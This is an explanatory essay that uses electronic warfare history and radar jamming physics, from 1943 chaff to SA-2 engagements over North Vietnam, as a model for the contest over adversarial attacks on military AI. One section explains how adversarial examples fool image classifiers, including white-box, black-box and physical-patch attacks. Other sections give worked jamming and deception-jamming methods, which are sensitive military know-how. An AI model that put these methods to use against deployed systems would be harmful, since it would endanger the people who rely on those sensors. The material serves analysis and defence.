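# Electronic warfare countermeasure cycles as a model for military AI competition

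## Countermeasure cycles and the comparison with military AI

Electronic warfare is the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum to sense, to deny sensing to an enemy, and to protect one's own sensing and communication. Since the 1940s it has tended to move in cycles. One side fields a radar or a guided missile. The other side finds a countermeasure, a device or tactic that degrades the sensor or weapon, such as a transmitter that hides the radar's echoes in noise or a flare that draws a heat-seeking missile away from an engine. The first side then regains some of the lost performance with a counter-countermeasure, which is a change to the sensor or to how crews use it. The opponent soon starts looking for a way around that change.

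Armed forces kept buying radars throughout, knowing that an enemy could sometimes defeat them. Some analysts draw a lesson for artificial intelligence, which an enemy can also deceive. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that the US Department of Defense has experience of adopting technologies that it knew an adversary could defeat. They suggest that the electronic warfare of the Second World War "might serve as a reasonable reference point" for AI and its possible fragility. The lesson they take from that war is mostly the value of quickly noticing that a device has stopped working, withdrawing it and issuing something better. Their argument could easily be extended to a bolder claim, which they do not quite make, that militaries can live with fallible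 AI because they have lived with fallible sensors for eighty years.

Breaking Defense (2019) also likened attacks on AI to the codebreaking contests of the same war, and C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) drew on the war to argue that countermeasures are important. Chinese forces are already rehearsing the contest. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a night exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side's AI-assisted targeting directed fire at these false targets, which revealed the positions of the firing guns, and exercise control ruled more than half of those fire units destroyed. Although this was an exercise and the explanation came from the winning commander, it shows what Chinese forces expect to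 do.

### What radars and missiles need to know

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes. The waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, and the range is that speed multiplied by half the delay between pulse and echo, because the pulse travels out and back. The direction of the antenna when the echo is strongest gives the bearing and elevation. *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*, a transcription of articles from a wartime American radar magazine, describes the Würzburg, a small German radar that directed anti-aircraft guns. It could pick up a single heavy bomber at 35 kilometres, and it continuously passed range, bearing and elevation to a mechanical computer that worked out where to aim.

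Unlike a shell, a guided missile can turn in flight, so it needs updated information until it reaches the target, especially the target's direction and how that direction is changing. In some designs, a radar on the ground tracks both the missile and the aircraft, and a computer sends steering commands by radio. In others, a sensor in the missile's nose, called a seeker, follows either radar energy reflected from the target or the heat of its engine. An opponent can try to disrupt any of these measurements.

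### One turn of the cycle: chaff over Germany in 1943

Chaff consists of thin reflecting strips that an aircraft drops to fill a radar screen with false echoes. A strip reflects best when it is half as long as the radar's wavelength. Germany's ground-based Würzburg radars worked at 53.5 centimetres and the Lichtenstein radars on its night fighters at 61, so strips about 27 centimetres long degraded both. Britain and Germany had each discovered this, but each held back for fear of revealing the technique to the other. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Royal Air Force withheld chaff for more than a year. Churchill authorised its use only after British engineers had modified their own radars to limit its effect.

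On the night of 24–25 July 1943, 746 bombers attacking Hamburg dropped 92 million radar-reflecting strips. O'Dell, in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, an essay in the RAF's *Air Power Review*, compares the echoes to those of 11,000 aircraft. The radars that directed the guns, searchlights and fighters lost their targets in the clutter. The attackers lost 1.5 per cent of their bombers, compared with 7.2 per cent in a raid on the same city in similar weather a year earlier.

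Three more raids on Hamburg followed within ten days, and losses rose to 2.2, 3.6 and then 4.1 per cent. An official RAF history reproduced on ibiblio gives 4.1 per cent as Bomber Command's loss rate for the whole of 1942. By this rough comparison, the gain had disappeared in under two weeks, but chaff still worked, and losses on a single raid also depend on weather and route.

The Germans recovered first by changing their tactics. Their old system had confined each fighter to a box of sky, where controllers used ground radar to steer it towards one bomber. Controllers now broadcast a running commentary on the whole bomber stream, whose route was marked by the chaff. In a method called Wild Boar, fighters gathered over the burning city and hunted by eye. In another, Tame Boar, twin-engined night fighters slipped into the stream and attacked it along its entire route. The Government of Canada's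 *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of Canadian official history, quotes a German radar operator who said that radar had nothing to do with his crew's success over Berlin. They had spotted their first victim silhouetted against the light of the raid. On 31 August Bomber Command sent 622 aircraft to Berlin and lost 47, or 7.6 per cent. RAF studies had estimated that a force became ineffective at a loss rate of 7 per cent.

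Technical fixes took longer to arrive, although work on them had begun before the attack. According to a wartime German timetable in *Düppel considerations* (*Düppel* was the German name for chaff), the air ministry called for immediate action in October 1942 and a test station recommended a fix in January 1943. This is hard to reconcile with O'Dell's statement that Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, forbade even research into countermeasures in 1942. Either the ban was not obeyed or it did not reach everyone. The recommended fix used the Doppler effect. An aircraft moving towards the radar shifts the frequency of the echo, while drifting foil hardly does. Engineers demonstrated the fix on 10 August, and in September they showed a second device that let operators hear the flutter of propellers in a genuine echo. Both reduced the radar's range, but prisoners captured in Normandy the following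 year told the Allies that the modifications were worth having.

Meanwhile, German night fighters received a new radar, the SN-2, which used frequencies that the existing strips did not affect. Average bomber losses over Germany rose from 4.1 per cent in November 1943 to 6.3 per cent in January 1944, and losses in a raid on Nuremberg at the end of March reached 11.9 per cent. The British regained the advantage in April. O'Dell's thesis is that their electronic warfare was the main reason, though he concedes that the invasion of France and German fuel shortages were also significant.

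Chaff was still worth carrying even as it became less effective. On a night in March 1944, strong winds scattered both the strips and the bombers, and radar-guided guns shot down 50 of the 72 aircraft lost. Both radars and countermeasures can remain useful for years after the enemy has found ways to counter them.

### How an image classifier works, and how to fool one

Much military AI learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, give the simple case of a classifier that assigns an image a label, such as jeep, truck, tank or none of these. The classifier is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training requires a large collection of correctly labelled pictures. A program runs a picture through the network, compares the output with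 the correct label, and computes a number, the loss, that measures the error. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a learned system get it wrong. The usual way to make one reverses the training procedure. Write L(x, y, w) for the loss on a picture x with correct label y and parameters w. Training adjusts w to make L small on a fixed set of pictures. The attacker instead keeps w fixed and looks for a change d to the picture, too small to be noticed, that makes L(x + d, y, w) large. The calculation shows which way to change each pixel. Zhang and colleagues cite a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern led a vision system to label it a rifle. An attacker in the field cannot edit the pixels in an enemy's camera, so a military attack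 has to use a physical change, such as a printed patch on a vehicle's roof. In the RAND experiments, this was much harder to do successfully.

The attacker needs w for this calculation and, in a white-box attack, has it, along with everything else about the target model. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the model, so they train a substitute on whatever data is available and make adversarial examples against that. These examples often fool the real target too, an effect known as transfer. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of research on attacks against learned systems, object that "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance. Anyone attacking a vehicle classifier knows that it works on pixels and that its training pictures contained vehicles. Most real opponents would fall between the two extremes.

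Britain was in an intermediate position of this kind in 1943. It needed the wavelength of the German radars to cut chaff to the right length, and anyone with a receiver can measure the wavelength of a radar in use. A British listening aircraft had picked up the signal of the Lichtenstein night-fighter radar near 490 megahertz, and the German crew who defected to Scotland that May brought a complete set with them. A classifier that only processes photographs transmits no signal, so an opponent has to steal it, query it or guess how it works.

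### Answering the last attack or anticipating the next

Biggio and Roli distinguish two kinds of arms race. In a reactive one, the attacker studies the defence and finds a way through, then the designer studies the attack and closes the gap. Their example is spam. Filters learned to recognise its vocabulary, so spammers misspelled the telltale words and added innocent ones. Around 2005 they moved the text into images. Defenders responded with software that read text in images, and spammers added visual noise to defeat it. Defenders then trained classifiers on the images' appearance. The volume of image spam fell, and spammers moved on to other tricks.

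Before releasing a system, a proactive designer works out who might attack it and how, simulates those attacks, builds defences where they seem necessary, and repeats the process. Biggio and Roli note that the reactive approach offers no protection against an attack that nobody has yet seen.

Britain was proactive about chaff, hardening its own radars before using it, and the Germans were already testing a partial fix when the first strips fell. Both could prepare because chaff is easy to imagine once one understands radar. It is less clear whether designers of machine learning systems can prepare in the same way. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for NATO's air power centre, argues that the conditions under which adversarial attacks succeed are unintuitive to people, which makes it hard to predict when or where an attack will occur, or how the system will respond.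 In his view, machine learning was never designed to face intelligent opponents, and war gives opponents the time and motive to look for its weak points.

### A fair description, and a reassuring one?

The comparison with electronic warfare involves two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is a descriptive claim that military AI will go through the same rounds of deception and repair. That requires several conditions that held over Hamburg. The German controllers knew within minutes that something was wrong, they could work out what it was, they had remedies with tolerable drawbacks, and those remedies caused the British further difficulties.

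The countermeasure cycle would fit military AI competition less well if attacks on AI went unnoticed, if attackers who knew about a repair could easily undo it, or if someone built a permanent defence. Operators can tell that something is wrong when phantom bombers fill a radar screen, but a classifier that misses a tank shows only an empty field. Zhang and colleagues accept that this puts the defender at a disadvantage. CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* considers a permanent defence unlikely in the neighbouring field of cyber defence, where even robust learned systems could have flaws for attackers to exploit.

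The RAND study cannot settle this by itself, because it examined only attacks that hide objects and left decoys for later work. Chaff worked by flooding the defence with false targets, as the decoy guns did in the Gobi, so the study did not test the kind of attack that most resembles chaff, its historical reference point.

The wartime record is less reassuring than the analogy implies about the other claim, that the cycle is nothing to be afraid of. Bomber Command lost 1,047 aircraft between November 1943 and March 1944. The cycle was manageable for Bomber Command because it had replacements. Its available crews had nearly doubled since January 1943, from 515 to 974, while the German night-fighter force added only 67 crews in the year from March 1943.

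The comparison with electronic warfare would not be reassuring for AI if a single failure could do harm that no later patch could undo. Alhajjar gives the example of an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly vehicles for hostile ones. Another would be a defence that collapses in the opening days of a short war. Quick and cheap repairs would make the comparison more reassuring, and Zhang and colleagues expect that software updates could reach the field within hours once someone has detected the attack and written the fix. Their main finding is that attacks meant to hide objects from AI systems are mostly too difficult to carry out in the field. If they are right, armies may be able to rely on such systems for reasons unrelated to the history of radar.

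## How jamming blinds or deceives a radar, and how radars resist it

A radar's pulse has to travel to the aircraft and back, while a jammer's signal travels only one way. This gives the jammer a large advantage at long range, where even a weak transmitter can drown out the echo. The advantage shrinks as the aircraft approaches. Inside a certain distance, called the burn-through range, the echo is strong enough for the radar to detect the aircraft despite the jamming. Anyone who knows a few facts about the radar and the jammer can calculate that distance.

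### The jamming-to-signal ratio

Consider an aircraft that carries its own jammer and is at range R from the radar. The radar transmits with power Pt through an antenna of gain Gt, meaning that the beam is Gt times as strong as it would be if the antenna radiated equally in all directions. By the time the pulse reaches the aircraft it has spread over a sphere of area 4πR², and the aircraft scatters part of it back. The radar cross-section σ, an area in square metres, measures how much. The echo spreads over a second sphere on the way home, so its strength at the radar is

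S = Pt·Gt·σ / (4πR²)²

The jammer transmits with power Pj through an antenna of gain Gj, and its signal spreads only once:

J = Pj·Gj / (4πR²)

The echo therefore falls with the fourth power of range and the jamming with the square. Both arrive at the same antenna from the same direction, so the size of the receiving antenna makes no difference to the comparison. Bandwidth does. A radar receiver lets in only a narrow band of frequencies, of width Br. A noise jammer usually spreads its power over a wider band, Bj, and only the fraction Br/Bj gets into the receiver. Multiplying J by that fraction and dividing by S gives the jamming-to-signal ratio:

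J/S = 4π·Pj·Gj·R²·Br / (Pt·Gt·σ·Bj)

The jamming stops working when this ratio falls below some minimum, m. Putting m in place of J/S and solving for R gives the burn-through range:

Rb = √[ m·Pt·Gt·σ·Bj / (4π·Pj·Gj·Br) ]

The value of m depends on the radar. radartutorial.eu's *Self Protection Jammer* sets it at 1, where echo and jamming are equal. One example in the *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012), a reference work from the US Navy's Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, uses 4. *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack*, course material from the US Air Force Academy's engineering department, gives about 10 for a modern radar, because the radar's processing can extract a usable track despite much stronger jamming.

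Take a radar with a peak power of 250 kilowatts, an antenna gain of 10,000 and a receiver bandwidth of 2 megahertz. A fighter with a radar cross-section of 5 square metres carries a 100-watt jammer with an antenna gain of 10, which spreads its noise over 20 megahertz. If m is 10, then

Rb = √[ 10 × 250,000 × 10,000 × 5 × 20 / (4π × 100 × 10 × 2) ] ≈ 10,000 metres

At 40 kilometres the jamming is 160 times as strong as the echo, at 20 kilometres 40 times, and at 10 kilometres 10 times, which is where the radar recovers the fighter. Jammer power is under the square root, so quadrupling it to 400 watts halves the burn-through range to 5 kilometres. Getting down to 1 kilometre would take 10 kilowatts, a hundred times the original power. (A smaller radar cross-section helps in the same way as a stronger jammer.)

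A missile whose seeker follows radar energy reflected from the target cannot improve the ratio of echo to jamming by flying closer. The echo and the jamming travel the same path from the aircraft to the missile, so the ratio depends only on the distance between the aircraft and the radar that illuminates it. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division works through four simplified intercepts, all launched at 50 nautical miles, and the ratio changes by no more than a factor of four during the missile's flight in any of them.

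Air forces also put jammers on separate aircraft that stay outside missile range. The jamming then reaches the radar at a roughly constant strength while the attackers' echoes grow, so the ratio of jamming to echo falls sixteenfold each time the attackers halve their distance. These stand-off jammers often also have to work through the radar's side lobes, the weak parts of the antenna's pattern that point away from the main beam. Side-lobe gain is usually less than a thousandth of the main beam's, so the jammer then needs at least a thousand times the power for the same effect.

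### Hiding the echo in noise

Noise jamming hides an aircraft's echo by transmitting noise on the radar's frequencies. Strong noise appears on the operator's screen as a bright streak in the direction of the jammer. The echo is lost in the streak, so the operator no longer knows the aircraft's range but still has its bearing. If the noise also gets in through the side lobes, streaks appear in other directions, and the operator can't easily tell which one points at the jammer. An operator can mistake weak noise for a fault in the radar.

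A jammer has limited power, so its crew must decide how wide a band of frequencies to spread it across. Spot jamming concentrates the power on one narrow band. In the example above, a jammer that matched the radar's 2-megahertz band would cut the burn-through range from 10 kilometres to about 3. The crew must know the radar's frequency, and the jamming fails if the radar switches to another.

Barrage jamming covers a wide band, so the radar can't escape by changing frequency within it, but most of the jammer's power falls outside the band the radar is receiving. In an example from the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, a 500-watt jammer spreads its noise over 200 megahertz, and a radar with a 3-megahertz receiver takes in only 7.5 watts of that power. If the fighter's jammer covered 200 megahertz, the burn-through range would grow to about 32 kilometres.

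Swept jamming moves a narrow-band signal back and forth across a wide band of frequencies. Each radar in the wide band receives the full strength of the jamming, but only part of the time, and it can recover between sweeps if they are too slow. Fast sweeps can have nearly the same effect as continuous jamming because a receiver's circuits keep oscillating briefly after each burst.

### Giving the radar a false target

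A radar always burns through a noise jammer of fixed power at some range, and USAFA ECE's *Demo — Jammer / J/S Explorer* gives this as the reason for using deception jamming instead. Deception jamming sends the radar false echoes so that it tracks a target where there is none. It takes much less power than noise jamming because the imitation pulses fit the receiver's band and the jammer transmits only in short bursts. But the jammer needs far more detailed information about the radar's pulses and how the radar scans.

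Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025) distinguish a jammer on the target, which can make the radar estimate a false path for a real aircraft, from a stand-off jammer, which can fill the radar's picture with several false aircraft. The false aircraft waste the defenders' time but do not break a track that the radar already has. To break a track, the jammer has to interfere with the measurements that maintain it.

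The best-known method is range-gate pull-off. Once a radar is tracking an aircraft, it ignores every echo except those that arrive within a short interval around the expected time. This interval is the range gate, and the radar keeps it centred on the strongest signal inside it. USAFA ECE's *Reading — Active Deception* describes how a jammer exploits that rule:

1. The jammer records the radar's pulse and immediately sends back a copy, which lands on top of the real echo. The display still shows one target in the right place, only brighter. As the jammer increases its power, the receiver automatically reduces its own sensitivity to avoid overloading, and the real echo sinks out of sight.
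2. The jammer then waits slightly longer before sending each copy. Every extra microsecond adds 150 metres to the apparent range. The gate follows the copy, and the display shows an aircraft moving away at a believable speed.
3. When the gate is well clear of the real aircraft, the jammer switches off. The gate is now empty. The radar continues for a while along the aircraft's predicted path, finds nothing, and has to start searching again.

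If the radar finds the aircraft again, the jammer repeats the process. Velocity-gate pull-off works the same way on radars that track Doppler shift, except that the jammer gradually changes the frequency of its copies instead of their delay. A jammer can do both at once, so that the false range and speed are consistent if the radar compares them.

Angle deception makes a radar misjudge the target's direction. Many older tracking radars swing their beam in a small circle around the target aircraft. If the aircraft is off-centre, its echo grows and fades once per circuit, and the timing of the peak shows which way to turn the antenna. The jammer detects this rhythm and transmits most strongly when the beam is pointing furthest from the aircraft. The combined signal then peaks on the wrong side of the circle, and the antenna turns away from the aircraft. Some radars keep the transmitted beam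 still and swing only the receiving beam, so the jammer has no rhythm to detect. The jammer can still vary its power at each likely rate in turn, disturbing the tracking whenever it passes the right one.

Early repeaters made poor copies, which a good receiver could reject. Current jammers use digital radio-frequency memory, which stores the radar's pulse as a series of samples and can replay it with any delay, frequency shift or strength. The copy is accurate enough to pass the filter the radar uses to pick out its own pulses.

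Range-gate pull-off resembles an adversarial example more closely than chaff or noise does. It exploits a rule that works well in ordinary conditions, "follow the strongest return", and the display looks normal during the attack. USAFA ECE notes that a radar tracking a false echo can be worse off than one full of noise, since nothing shows that it has failed. So attacks can also go unnoticed in systems that don't use machine learning. However, the radar's operators do find out when the gate turns out to be empty, usually within the same engagement, while a classifier's users may never find out.

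### How radars resist jamming

Each counter-countermeasure removes a particular weakness in a radar but, according to USAFA ECE's *Reading — Electromagnetic Protect*, adds complexity, weight and expense, so radar designers have to choose among them.

Frequency agility means changing the radar's frequency from pulse to pulse, so that the enemy can't predict which frequency to spot jam. If a radar hops among 20 channels and the enemy jams four of them, 80 per cent of the pulses get through. The enemy can jam all 20, but then the jamming in each is only a twentieth as strong as it would be on a single channel, and the burn-through range grows by a factor of about 4.5. The radar needs a transmitter and antenna that work well over the whole band, and it remains vulnerable to a powerful enough barrage jammer.

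Quadrupling the transmitter power improves the ratio enough to double the burn-through range. But it also doubles the distance at which an enemy's warning receiver can pick up the radar, because that signal travels only one way, while the range at which the radar detects an unjammed aircraft grows by just 41 per cent.

Pulse compression gets a similar benefit without raising the peak power. The radar transmits a long pulse with a code built into it, such as a steady rise in frequency, and a filter in the receiver squeezes the returning echo into a short, strong peak. Noise doesn't carry the code, so the filter doesn't strengthen it. The gain is the bandwidth multiplied by the length of the pulse. A pulse of 50 microseconds with a bandwidth of 2 megahertz has a gain of 100, which increases the burn-through range tenfold compared with a short, uncoded pulse of the same peak power and bandwidth.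 The long pulse also creates a blind zone, because a radar that uses one antenna to transmit and receive can't do both at once. With a 50-microsecond pulse, it misses echoes from anything within 7.5 kilometres. Pulse compression also defeats simple repeaters that don't reproduce the code, but it does little against digital memory, which copies the whole pulse, including the code.

Designers first make the side lobes as weak as they can, to keep out jamming from other directions. Against a stand-off jammer, side lobes ten times weaker let the radar detect an attacking aircraft at about 1.8 times the previous range. Two other methods use an extra antenna. A sidelobe blanker compares the signals from the extra and main antennas, and briefly switches the receiver off if they show that a pulse came from the side. The radar loses any real echo that arrives in that moment, so blanking suits short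 pulses but would leave the radar blind under continuous noise. A sidelobe canceller deals with continuous noise by subtracting the extra antenna's signal from the main one. It works best against a narrowband jammer, and it needs several extra antennas to deal with several jammers in different directions.

Monopulse tracking does not depend on the regular scan that angle deception exploits. The radar receives each echo in several slightly different beams at once and compares them, so it can find the direction from a single pulse. A jamming signal that grows and fades changes all the beams together and does not affect the comparison. Monopulse needs several closely matched receiving channels, and jammers have found other ways to attack it. One is to transmit waves polarised at right angles to the radar's own, although the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division cautions that this takes a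 strong jamming signal. Another is to tow a small repeater on a cable behind the aircraft, which gives the radar a brighter target in a different place.

Doppler filtering, which German engineers tried in 1943, rejects echoes with little or no frequency shift, such as those from chaff. It also tends to remove aircraft flying across the beam, because they are neither approaching nor receding. An active decoy can get through by imitating the frequency shift of a moving aircraft.

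The contest over range-gate pull-off has gone through several rounds. A copy that the jammer sends after receiving the pulse always arrives slightly later than the real echo, so a radar can protect itself by tracking the leading edge of the returning signal. But if the radar sends its pulses at regular intervals, the jammer can predict the next one and place a false echo ahead of the real one. The radar can respond by varying the intervals at random, but then it can't use a moving-target indicator, a common Doppler filter that compares successive echoes, and it becomes more vulnerable to chaff. One fix can weaken another, and an enemy can exploit this by using two countermeasures together.

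Finally, the defenders can use the jamming to locate or attack its source. A noise jammer reveals its direction, and two radars in different places can find its position by comparing bearings. According to radartutorial.eu, the jamming then achieves only a delay. Some missiles can also switch to a home-on-jam mode and steer towards the noise, which removes much of the safety that an aircraft gets from jamming continuously. The crew can counter this by towing the jammer at a distance from the aircraft or turning it off, and two aircraft can transmit alternately so that the apparent direction keeps changing.

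### What engineers can calculate, and what they can't

Power, gain, bandwidth, cross-section and distance are physical quantities that one side sets and the other can measure or estimate. An engineer can therefore usually explain why a countermeasure worked and give the range at which it will stop working. An exercise from the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division describes an aircraft 31 kilometres from a radar, with a jammer that produces a jamming-to-signal ratio of 4.2. If the technique needs a ratio of 10, the jammer is too weak by a factor of about 2.4, and the Division suggests using a stronger one. Alhajjar complained that people find it hard to predict when attacks on learned systems will succeed, but a simple calculation can show when noise jamming will work.

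Some of that precision is misleading, because much depends on m. Its value depends on the radar's circuits and software as well as physics, and the enemy may know about those circuits and software only from intelligence reports. More jamming also isn't always better. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division warns that in some modern radars, an excessive jamming-to-signal ratio can cause the signal processor to ignore the jamming or switch to a special anti-jamming mode.

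The operator affects m too. In typical figures from the same handbook, a skilled operator can pick out a signal two to six times as strong as the noise, while automatic detection needs one 10 to 25 times as strong. Other things being equal, replacing automatic detection with a skilled operator helps as much as increasing the radar's power four- or fivefold.

A correct formula can be useless if an unexpected change by the enemy makes its inputs wrong. *Tactics and Techniques of Electronic Warfare*, Nalty's official US Air Force history of the air war against North Vietnam, describes missile radars that appeared on an unexpected frequency band in 1972. None of the heavy American jamming in the old bands reached the new receivers, so American officers had to turn to a jammer designed mainly for use against fighters' radars.

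Crews could also change how they fought without changing the radar. Some North Vietnamese missile units kept their tracking radar warmed up but silent, took the target's position from other radars, and transmitted only when the target was within range. From 1968 they also had an optical sight, which radar jammers could not affect but which needed good visibility. One site could transmit to draw the Americans' attention while another tracked the aircraft by eye and fired from a different direction. When a site tracked by eye, the Americans could jam only the commands to the missile and the missile's reply.

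## Missiles, jamming pods and radar hunters over North Vietnam, 1965 to 1972

The North Vietnamese crews who kept their radars silent were responding to an American measure, and the Americans soon responded in turn. These exchanges lasted from July 1965, when a Soviet-built missile first brought down an American aircraft over North Vietnam, to the end of December 1972. Nalty's official history covers them in detail, but it draws on American records and lacks the most secret intelligence, so it is more reliable on what the Americans did than on what the North Vietnamese intended.

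### The SA-2 and its Fan Song radar

The SA-2 was a two-stage missile 10.6 metres long with a warhead of 190 kilograms. A battery had up to six launchers, a search radar that could detect aircraft about 185 kilometres away, and a tracking radar, known in the West as Fan Song, with about a third of that range. Smithsonian Magazine puts the minimum crew at five (three radar operators, a controller and a commander), not counting maintenance and support staff. An engagement went like this:

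1. The search radar found an aircraft and Fan Song picked it up. One of Fan Song's two long antennas scanned from side to side and the other up and down, which together gave the aircraft's direction, height and range.
2. Some 30 to 40 seconds before launch, the operators doubled the number of pulses the radar sent each second, to get a sharper picture.
3. The missile took off. Within four seconds a separate dish began sending it steering commands by radio. A beacon on the missile transmitted back, so that the two antennas could track the missile as well as the aircraft, and a computer used both positions to work out the next command.
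4. About 23 seconds after launch, and 300 metres short of the calculated meeting point, another command armed the warhead. A small radar fuze set it off near the aircraft, with a lethal radius of 45 to 60 metres.

Picking up a target, locking on and launching took about 75 seconds, and the Fan Song radar could direct missiles at only one target at a time. The missile had a range of 31 kilometres. It could not hit anything closer than 9 kilometres, because it needed that distance to shed its booster and arm itself. It also could not hit anything below an altitude of about 900 metres, where the radar could not follow a fast aircraft.

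### 1. Missiles drive aircraft down to the guns

On 24 July 1965 an American reconnaissance aircraft picked up a signal from a Fan Song radar and radioed a warning. Moments later a missile exploded beneath four F-4 fighters flying at 7,000 metres, destroying one and damaging the other three. Barker (1994), in *The SA-2 and Wild Weasel*, points out that Air Force leaders had known about Soviet anti-aircraft missiles since the early 1950s, but commanders in the Pacific were not ready for this one. The Air Force was testing a jammer against Fan Song by the end of 1963, but in July 1965 it still had nothing that worked on a fighter in combat.

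Three days later, 46 F-105 fighter-bombers attacked two missile sites and nearby barracks. They flew at 15 to 30 metres, too low for the missiles to hit them but exposed to automatic weapons fire. Gunners shot down four, and a fifth was damaged and collided with its escort on the way home. The Air Force lost six aircraft, and five men were killed or captured. Photographs suggested that one of the sites might have been a decoy, built to draw the bombers within range of the guns. The US Navy tried the same low-level tactics on 13 August, lost five aircraft and two pilots, and found no launchers.

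Light and medium guns caused 90 per cent of American losses between March and December 1965. The SA-2 therefore did much of its damage indirectly, by forcing pilots into the range of other weapons.

### 2. Warning receivers, and radars that give no warning

The doubled pulse rate and the steering signal each indicated that a missile was coming, and American combat aircraft soon carried receivers that could detect them. A pilot who saw the missile in time could make a hard diving or climbing turn that it could not follow.

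North Vietnamese crews responded by keeping Fan Song silent until the last moment. When they switched it on, they went directly to the high pulse rate, so there was no doubling for the receiver to detect. The pilot lost up to 40 seconds of warning and had to rely on the steering signal, which began at or after launch. Around Hanoi, the many radars often saturated the receivers, and aircrews had to watch for missiles by eye. By 1972 the aircrews who hunted radars wanted 2,400 metres of clear air between themselves and any cloud below, so that they had time to see a missile and dodge it.

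The doubling was only an operating habit, so the crews could drop it. A warning system trained on recordings from 1965 might well have relied on the doubling too and failed in the same way, and its users might not have known which feature of the signal it depended on.

### 3. Radar hunters, and radars that switch off

The Air Force needed six to eight hours to turn a photograph of a missile battery into an air strike, and a battery could pack up and leave in three. In November 1965, four modified two-seat F-100 fighters arrived in Thailand under the name Wild Weasel. Each carried receivers that compared the strength of a radar signal at several points on the aircraft to work out its direction. A second crew member, the electronic warfare officer, read the bearings while the pilot flew and searched for the site.

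Guns shot down one of the four on 20 December. Two days later another crew followed a Fan Song signal through mountain valleys, rising over each ridge to take a new bearing, and found the radar van in what looked like a village. They marked it with rockets for the F-105s behind them to bomb. This was the only site the Weasels helped destroy during their trial, which ended in January 1966.

From April 1966 the Weasels also fired Shrike, an anti-radiation missile, which homes on an enemy radar's transmissions. Shrike could home from beyond the SA-2's range, but the crew could not measure the distance to the radar. They dived towards it, pulled up, and lobbed the missile at an angle read from a table, which assumed for simplicity that every radar was at sea level. In the first three months they fired 107 Shrikes, with one confirmed hit and 38 probable ones. The Weasels' losses were severe, and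 by mid-August only four of the 11 newer F-105 models sent to Thailand that summer could still fly.

The operators could easily notice an aircraft diving straight at their radar, and they learned to switch off when they saw it launch a Shrike. They also learned to recognise the Weasels' usual group of four and to wait until it had gone. They cut their transmissions from 10 or 12 minutes to three or less by relying on search radars and ground observers. But an SA-2 in flight lost its guidance if its crew switched off the radar, so each shutdown also helped the Americans.

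The Americans built on this by shifting the Weasels' main job, between the summer of 1966 and the spring of 1967, from destroying radars to keeping them switched off. The Weasels made mock attacks on suspected sites, and sometimes flew close to the bombers so that radar operators would mistake them for part of the formation. In March 1968 they received the Standard ARM, which cost about ten times as much as Shrike and had a memory circuit that kept it on course after the radar shut down. North Vietnamese crews countered it by briefly switching on a second radar of the same type as they shut down the first, which drew the missile away.

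The Air Force Security Service, which evaluated countermeasures, put an anti-radiation missile's chance of destroying its target at about 5 per cent, but that figure is uncertain. Of the 908 missiles that Air Force crews fired between April and September 1972, analysts confirmed three hits and listed another 96 as possible, so the true rate for those months could have been from 0.3 to 11 per cent. The missiles look more effective if one also counts the 185 active radars they forced to shut down in the same six months, some while guiding an SA-2. Short transmissions also gave radar operators less chance to burn through American jamming.

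Drenkowski and Grau's *Patterns and Predictability* translates later articles by Anatoliy Khyupenen, the Soviet general who directed the air defence advisers in Hanoi in 1972. He complained that crews were so afraid of Shrike that they fired at bombers without switching on their radars, which left them unable to pick out a target in the jamming. He reported that Shrike put only one battalion out of action in December 1972, and that it had left its radar on for 80 seconds. Drenkowski thinks Khyupenen understated the damage, because a returning American prisoner described a park near Hanoi with more than 400 wrecked radar vans.

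### 4. Jamming pods, and missiles aimed at the jamming

A self-protection pod is a jammer in a streamlined case hung under an aircraft's wing or body. The first one in Southeast Asia, the QRC-160-1, arrived in the spring of 1965. It failed because its internal parts could not take the stress of high-speed flight and its shape twisted the wing tips of the reconnaissance jets that carried it. The Air Force withdrew it and relied mainly on the EB-66, a converted light bomber that jammed from a distance. After a missile shot down an EB-66 in February 1966, new missile sites and fighter attacks gradually pushed these aircraft farther away. By July 1967 they were too far from Hanoi for their jamming to affect the Fan Songs there.

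A stronger pod, the QRC-160A-1 (later renamed ALQ-71), was ready by then. It weighed 90 kilograms and held four noise transmitters of 75 watts each, soon raised to 100 watts. Ground crews set the frequencies before take-off, and the pilot only had to turn the pod on and off.

F-105s tested jamming pods in combat from 26 September to 8 October 1966. On the last day, three groups of four attacked an oil depot near Hanoi. One aircraft was a late replacement without a pod, and both pods on another failed. These two met intense fire from radar-directed guns, and one also had to dodge a missile. The other two aircraft in their group, whose pods worked, met light to moderate fire, and the remaining eight saw neither missiles nor shells over the target. The comparison was unplanned and involved only 12 aircraft, but unlike most evidence from this war, it compared aircraft attacking the same target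 on the same day.

Two pods hid an aircraft in level flight until it was 8 to 10 nautical miles (15 to 19 kilometres) from the radar, where burn-through occurred. A battery needed 75 seconds to pick up a target and launch, and in that time a fighter flying at 250 metres a second covered about 19 kilometres. A crew that waited for burn-through before starting was therefore likely to be too late. Pilots could now approach at around 4,000 metres, well within the missiles' range but above the range of most of the light guns that had killed so many of them in 1965.

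One aircraft's pods were too weak to do this reliably, so fighters flew in fours and combined their noise. They had to stay close enough for the noise to overlap, but not so close that they became a single bright source that a missile crew could aim at. One wing settled on a formation about a kilometre across and 230 metres from top to bottom. But a steep turn pointed the strongest jamming away from the radar, enemy fighters could approach unseen from behind, and pilots had to leave the formation about a minute before diving on a target.

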